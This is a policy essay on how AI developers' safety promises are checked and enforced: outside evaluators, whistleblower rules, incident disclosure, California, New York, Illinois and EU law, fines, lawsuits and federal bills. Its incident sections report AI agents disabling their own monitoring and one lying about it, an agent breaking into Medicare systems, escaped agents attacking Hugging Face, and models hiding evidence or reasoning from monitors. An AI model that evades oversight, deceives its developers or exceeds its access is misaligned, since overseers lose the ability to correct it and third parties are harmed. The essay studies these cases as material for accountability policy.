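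METR says it accepts no payment for this work and discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove. Donations fund it, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. It does accept free access and model usage from the companies. Its critical review in May is better evidence of its independence than these policies, because a timid evaluator would have softened it.

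Gyges has a stronger case about staff and authority. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight. Legal authority isn't enough to make supervision effective, though. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its work, and in 2009 he told it that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they worked inside.

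Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk about verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants evaluators to investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other researchers can judge the evaluators too. This approach would expose a lenient evaluator faster than any rule about friendships. But it depends on the companies allowing publication, and the November assessment shows that they won't always do so.

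The partnership with Accenture has a more familiar problem, which is that Anthropic pays for it. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic, when announcing the partnership, acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture as a whole could afford to lose Anthropic's business, but the people in the unit that does the evaluating may feel less free to risk losing it.

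There is good evidence, though from a very different industry, that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, described in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013). They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it wasn't, and their factories then polluted less.

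AI developers could pay into a similar pool, and a public body could assign the evaluators. The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so we don't know how much assignment alone would achieve. It is also much easier to repeat a measurement of a chimney's emissions than to check a judgement about whether a model might deceive its makers. Few organisations can do this work safely. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and had tried and failed to reach its internal data in May. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but a developer would be right to worry about handing its secrets to a less careful evaluator chosen by lottery.

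A law could deal with the question of authority more easily. One of Amodei's five principles for legislation is that companies should have embedded evaluators. If Congress required them, a company couldn't remove them after a bad review.

### What employees can reveal

Employees know things that an outside inspector wouldn't think to ask about. The public learned only through insiders that OpenAI's safety team hadn't received all the computing power it was promised. But employees who speak out may lose their jobs, their careers in a small industry, and their shares, which the warning could also make less valuable.

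In May 2024 Kelsey Piper revealed in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the terms. The next month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about involved nothing illegal.

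California's Senate Bill 53 partly closes that gap. Since January 2026 it has protected whistleblowers at these companies, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. They are protected if they tell the authorities, or a suitable person inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on older laws, and the act doesn't protect anyone who goes to a newspaper.

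All Anthropic staff can anonymously report possible breaches of its policy, either to the officer in charge of the policy or to at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. The board gets a summary every quarter. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that such terms exist. It makes no similar promise about confidentiality agreements, which could still prevent an employee from giving the details that would make a warning convincing. The reporting system also covers only breaches of the policy, so staff couldn't use it to report a dangerous model that Anthropic built while following every step.

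### How the public hears about accidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most were from May or June. Four days later, the company described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

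OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these two cases, since outsiders would probably never have found them. But a list of cases is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out whatever the monitoring missed and OpenAI decides what to include. A company with better monitoring will also find more cases to report, so a rival that monitors less carefully, or publishes nothing, can seem safer.

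The worst delay involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. An OpenAI agent broke into one of its data portals in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Either OpenAI knew in June and didn't tell the government for about three months, or its monitoring failed to detect the break-in for most of that time.

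California's law might not have helped. It gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An incident generally qualifies only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach probably doesn't qualify, though the agent's lie about the monitoring might. OpenAI would have to send any required report to California's emergency office, not to the Australians, and the office's copy would be exempt from the state's public records law.

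People affected by an incident sometimes notice it themselves. Transluce reported an attempted hack of an Education Department website that OpenAI hadn't confirmed. Outsiders can also investigate afterwards, as METR did in August after the cyberattack on Hugging Face. Cotra thinks a careful reader of METR's findings can interpret that incident about as well as she can. But METR needed OpenAI's cooperation, whereas federal investigators of an airliner crash in the United States can demand records without the airline's consent.

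### Why internal models are the hardest to see

Once a company releases a model, millions of people use it and any researcher can test it, but only the company's own staff and software interact with a model kept inside the company. Outsiders may therefore learn nothing about an internal model until it breaks into a computer system. A company may use its strongest models internally for months, and they could be dangerous the whole time. For this reason, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) called for more openness about internal use and much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

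Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model only if the company decides that it poses significantly greater risks than the models already covered. Models that do large-scale research with full autonomy always count as posing such risks. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding, but it has no deadline for making the decision. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public can't read them.

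Even evaluators working inside a company may miss things, because they rely on the company's records of what its agents did. In October, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The UK institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which removes a useful way to check on them. The difficulty of checking also weakens any agreement to slow down, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop pacing themselves if their rivals can hide progress for too long.

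Promises to pause are also hard to check from outside. Someone outside a data centre might measure how much electricity it uses, but could not tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers. An evaluator embedded in the company could find out, but she would need the company's permission to publish what she found.

| Promise | Who could check it now | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or safety report | Anyone | Small: the document's existence is easy to check, its accuracy isn't |
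| Test models before release | Government institutes and private evaluators | Partial: they need the company's permission |
| Protect model weights from theft | Embedded evaluators and security staff | Large: publishing the details could help thieves |
| Limit what customers do with a model | The company and the customer | Large, especially for secret military work |
| Give safety research a share of computing power | Finance staff and embedded evaluators | Large: the one known case came from leaks |
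| Keep internal models under control | Embedded evaluators and the company's own monitors | Large: the company can cut the evidence, and monitors miss things |
| Report serious incidents | Victims, employees and outside investigators | Large: victims may not know, and investigators need an invitation |
| Pause or slow training | Embedded evaluators and employees | Large: no outsider has publicly confirmed the pauses of 2026 |

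## Who can make a company pay for breaking a promise?

California can fine a large AI company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework. European regulators can demand much more, and so can shareholders, attorneys general and people whom a model has harmed. Most of these routes work best when a company has plainly broken a precise promise, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

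### How the law turns a policy into a duty

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The framework must address catastrophic risks, which are risks that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

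Legislators mostly let companies decide what to put in their safety frameworks. A framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds and chooses safeguards, but the law sets no minimum for either. A company with a demanding framework therefore takes on more legal risk than one with a lax one.

A company can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. Read literally, the law would let a company drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish its justification a few weeks later.

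The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule covers interviews and blog posts as well as the framework. It matters for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy is separate from the document it uses to meet its legal duties. Under this rule, California could sue if Anthropic secretly ignored the policy while claiming to follow it, but not if Anthropic openly rewrote the policy, because that would involve no false statement.

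*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the think tank AEI's comparison of three state laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, adds that the evidence companies now have to disclose will help legislators write better rules later. Both are good reasons to start with transparency, but Singer and his co-writers also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

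New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, so New York could tighten its requirements without passing another law.

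Illinois went further in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315. From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit. But the developer still chooses its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did when their auditors reported false readings.

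The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if a company never made such promises or later rewrites its framework. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

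The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that limit. Anthropic has withdrawn its own pause commitment, but under the code it still has something close to one in Europe. Each company proposes its own limit, which weakens the commitment, but it must justify that limit to a regulator.

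### How large are the fines?

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day and $128,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum fines with that rate.

| Law | Fines possible from | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Can a company rewrite its framework alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | Yes, if it publishes its reasons |
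| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 | Yes, subject to any new state rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 8 minutes, then 23 | Yes, though auditors will check compliance |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days | Yes, but its legal duties stay the same |

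The state fines were once higher. California's legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Restoring those figures would make little difference, since Anthropic earns $30 million in about four hours.

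The European fine is less serious than it looks, because it depends on turnover in the previous financial year, when Anthropic was much smaller. At the rate of its third quarter, Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 would be $5.6 billion, so the largest fine it could expect in 2026 is roughly $168 million, or 22 hours of current sales. A fine in 2027 could reach about $1.5 billion if revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 at least matches the third.

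On the earlier rough estimate, Anthropic's six-week training delay might cost it $1 billion to $4 billion in sales. Even if California were certain to detect a breach, its fines would reach $1 billion only if a court counted a thousand violations, and the law doesn't specify how to count them. One violation for each day of a year-long breach would bring the total to $365 million, or two days of sales. If the company thought it had an even chance of escaping Europe's $1.5 billion fine, its expected loss would be $750 million, which is also less than the low estimate of the cost of delay.

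These fines can still deter companies from breaking promises that cost little to keep, such as a promise to publish a safety report. For promises that cost a lot to keep, the deterrent has to come from the court orders, bad publicity, wary customers and further lawsuits that follow a finding of guilt. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the European market probably deters a large developer more than the fine does.

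### The first cases

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking ability. The group argued that under OpenAI's own framework, this rating required safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied. The dispute shows that a company has an advantage when it is accused of breaking rules it wrote, because it can argue about what it meant by them.

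The cyberattack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap in SB 53. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't cover the attack and that its author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. Legislators had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

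California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it under older laws on November 16. The front page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies.

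If he can prove this, OpenAI could owe far more under the older law than under the new one. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, based on about 242,000 violations at $1,250 each. If a court counted one violation for each of a million Californians who used ChatGPT after reading a misleading assurance, OpenAI could owe up to $2.5 billion. A judge could also count far fewer violations, or decide that hardly anybody chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI tests unreleased models.

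*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesman's complaint that Bonta "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. The spokesman has a point, since Anthropic's models have escaped from sandboxes too. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If admissions like that mainly bring lawsuits, companies may keep fewer records. Aviation partly solves this problem by usually sparing American pilots a penalty if they promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential NASA system. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to hand over details of most incidents, and an arrangement like NASA's wouldn't protect a company that did that.

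A lawsuit can also take longer than the useful life of a model. California officials began suing lead paint makers in 2000, eventually arguing public nuisance, and the case ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Several advocacy groups sought a faster remedy on November 12, when they sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). But judges are usually reluctant to shut down an industry before a trial.

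The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive promises, and has often done so over privacy. In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about their data by accepting an order not to do it again. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. A similar order about AI safety would turn a company's vague assurances into duties, with heavy penalties for violating them. But the president chooses the commission's leaders, and Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves.

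### What can shareholders do?

Anthropic's safety claims now reach people who buy its shares, so false ones can break securities law. Investors who bought in the public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose the prospectus described safeguards that Anthropic didn't have, and the shares fell to $73 when this came out, $10 below the offer price. Buyers of the 980 million shares in the offering could claim up to $9.8 billion, many times what any American regulator could collect under the AI laws.

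Investors and regulators have won settlements from companies in other dangerous industries over statements about safety. After an explosion killed 29 people at a West Virginia coal mine in 2010, investors sued the mine's owner, Massey Energy, over its claims to put safety first, and the case settled for $265 million. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX following a fatal crash.

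In both cases, people had died before the investors sued. Courts often dismiss a phrase like "safety is our priority" as too vague for any investor to rely on, so plaintiffs need a specific claim and evidence that it was false. A company that sincerely promises something and later changes its mind usually hasn't lied. Lawyers who want to avoid these suits will advise companies to say "we would strongly consider pausing" instead of "we will pause".

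Securities law also protects shareholders, whose interests differ from the public's. If Anthropic skipped a safety test, beat its rivals to market and doubled its profits, its shares would probably rise and investors would have lost nothing. They can sue only if the share price falls when the truth comes out. A company that profits from breaking a safety promise is therefore unlikely to be punished under securities law, however much danger it creates for everyone else.

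### Liability and insurance

People harmed by a model can sue the company for negligence. They have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their loss. If the company broke its own safety framework, that can help them show the failure, because the framework suggests the company knew what care required. Proving the cause is often harder. A family poisoned in a terrorist attack would have to show that the attacker couldn't have carried it out without the model, and the company might hold the relevant records.

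Liability fails for the worst disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts add punitive damages for smaller accidents, to cover the disasters that the same carelessness could have caused. To use invented figures, if one in every thousand accidents like the Hugging Face attack would instead do $10 trillion in damage, the company should pay an extra $10 billion for each small accident.

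Weil's proposal would give companies a strong reason to avoid near misses, but the penalty depends entirely on a probability that nobody knows, which could be one in a thousand or one in a million. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's actual loss, so a legislature would probably have to authorise anything close to the proposal.

Insurers can enforce care before an accident. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect its customers' boilers and wouldn't insure unsafe ones. This works if the insurer can judge the danger, charges careful customers less and would lose a lot of its own money in an accident. The customer also has to need the cover. Without those conditions, insurance can make a company more careless, because somebody else will pay for its mistakes.

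AI developers meet few of these conditions today. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn why, but nobody has comparable records of AI disasters. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only a tiny fraction of the damage from an epidemic. The newspaper also reported that several large insurers were asking American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies.

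Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all of them contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion, which gives each a reason to watch the others. In return, the law caps their liability at about that amount. Frontier developers could join a similar pool, but a cap would protect them from paying the full cost of the disasters the public fears most.

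### Who would decide under a stronger law?

Amodei supported the state transparency laws but wrote in June that they were no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to airliners and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse a release if independent tests show unacceptable danger. His November essay outlines five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research is a small trial of the restraint a speed limit would require.

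Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), also published in June, is more detailed than the essay. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue, which would fix the main weakness of the state laws. Every large developer would need an independent evaluator, who could publish criticism of its risk reports. The framework offers several ways to block a dangerous model. In the most cautious, a government agency would have to go to court, and could act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on its own assessment of the risk.

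Anthropic has reason to want such limits. After its dispute with the Pentagon, it could reasonably fear that an official with broad power to block models would use that power to punish a company for disagreeing. But under them, the agency would have to wait even if its own scientists had noticed a danger that the evaluators missed.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised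 to rewrite it.

The critics were right that the bill fell short of what Anthropic had proposed in public. In its June framework, Anthropic suggested exploring licences for evaluators and opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a rigorous federal system. Anthropic may have thought only a weak bill could pass, but legislators should still judge the company by the text it circulates privately as well as by its essays. By late November Amodei was again arguing for a federal law that would be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with. Amodei also wrote that complying with such a law shouldn't protect companies from being sued for negligence.

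The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would take the decision away from companies and evaluators almost entirely. Besides banning superintelligence and pausing advanced development, it would outlaw any system with listed "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A company couldn't escape by rewriting its policy or finding a lenient auditor. But the list of traits is difficult to get right. Reason magazine argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use, and a narrower list might miss a dangerous system. Representative Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

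| Proposal | Who decides whether a model is too dangerous? | On what evidence? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, for comparison | The company | Its own tests | Before release, but the state can only sue afterwards |
| Amodei's June essay | The government | Tests by an approved outsider | Before release |
| Anthropic's June framework, most cautious version | A court, at an agency's request | Missing or inadequate reports, or an evaluator's findings | After a lawsuit, with temporary orders possible in an emergency |
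| Anthropic's October draft | A court, at the government's request | Proof of imminent catastrophic risk | After the government has proved its case |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in advance | Whether a system has the listed traits | As soon as the law takes effect |

Speed matters because a model can cause harm within days. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took three days to ground the aircraft and didn't have to ask a court. An AI agency that had to prove an imminent catastrophe might still be preparing its case when the next model came out. But the FAA had earlier let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. Amodei's comparison with airliners therefore also shows that an agency with strong powers can rely too heavily on the company it regulates.

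### Do voters care enough?

Americans don't much trust AI companies to control themselves. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 82% of voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. More neutral organisations found similar doubts. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In a Gallup survey that year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

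All three polls predate the hacking incidents of 2026, which probably didn't increase people's trust. But Pew also found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. And people can favour a rule in a poll without caring enough to vote for it, which leaves its details to the companies and campaigners who do care.

The November 2026 elections made stronger rules more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did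 poorly and those favouring safety rules did well, so legislators now have less reason to fear the companies' money.

Most of the issues that moved voters have little to do with whether a company keeps its safety promises. A Congress elected over electricity prices could focus on data centres and leave frontier models alone. Any bill also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, which Democrats don't have. Barmann reports that a comprehensive bill has stalled even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it. To win Republican votes, Democrats may have to agree to override state laws. If the federal law that replaced them were weak, companies could face smaller penalties than they do now.
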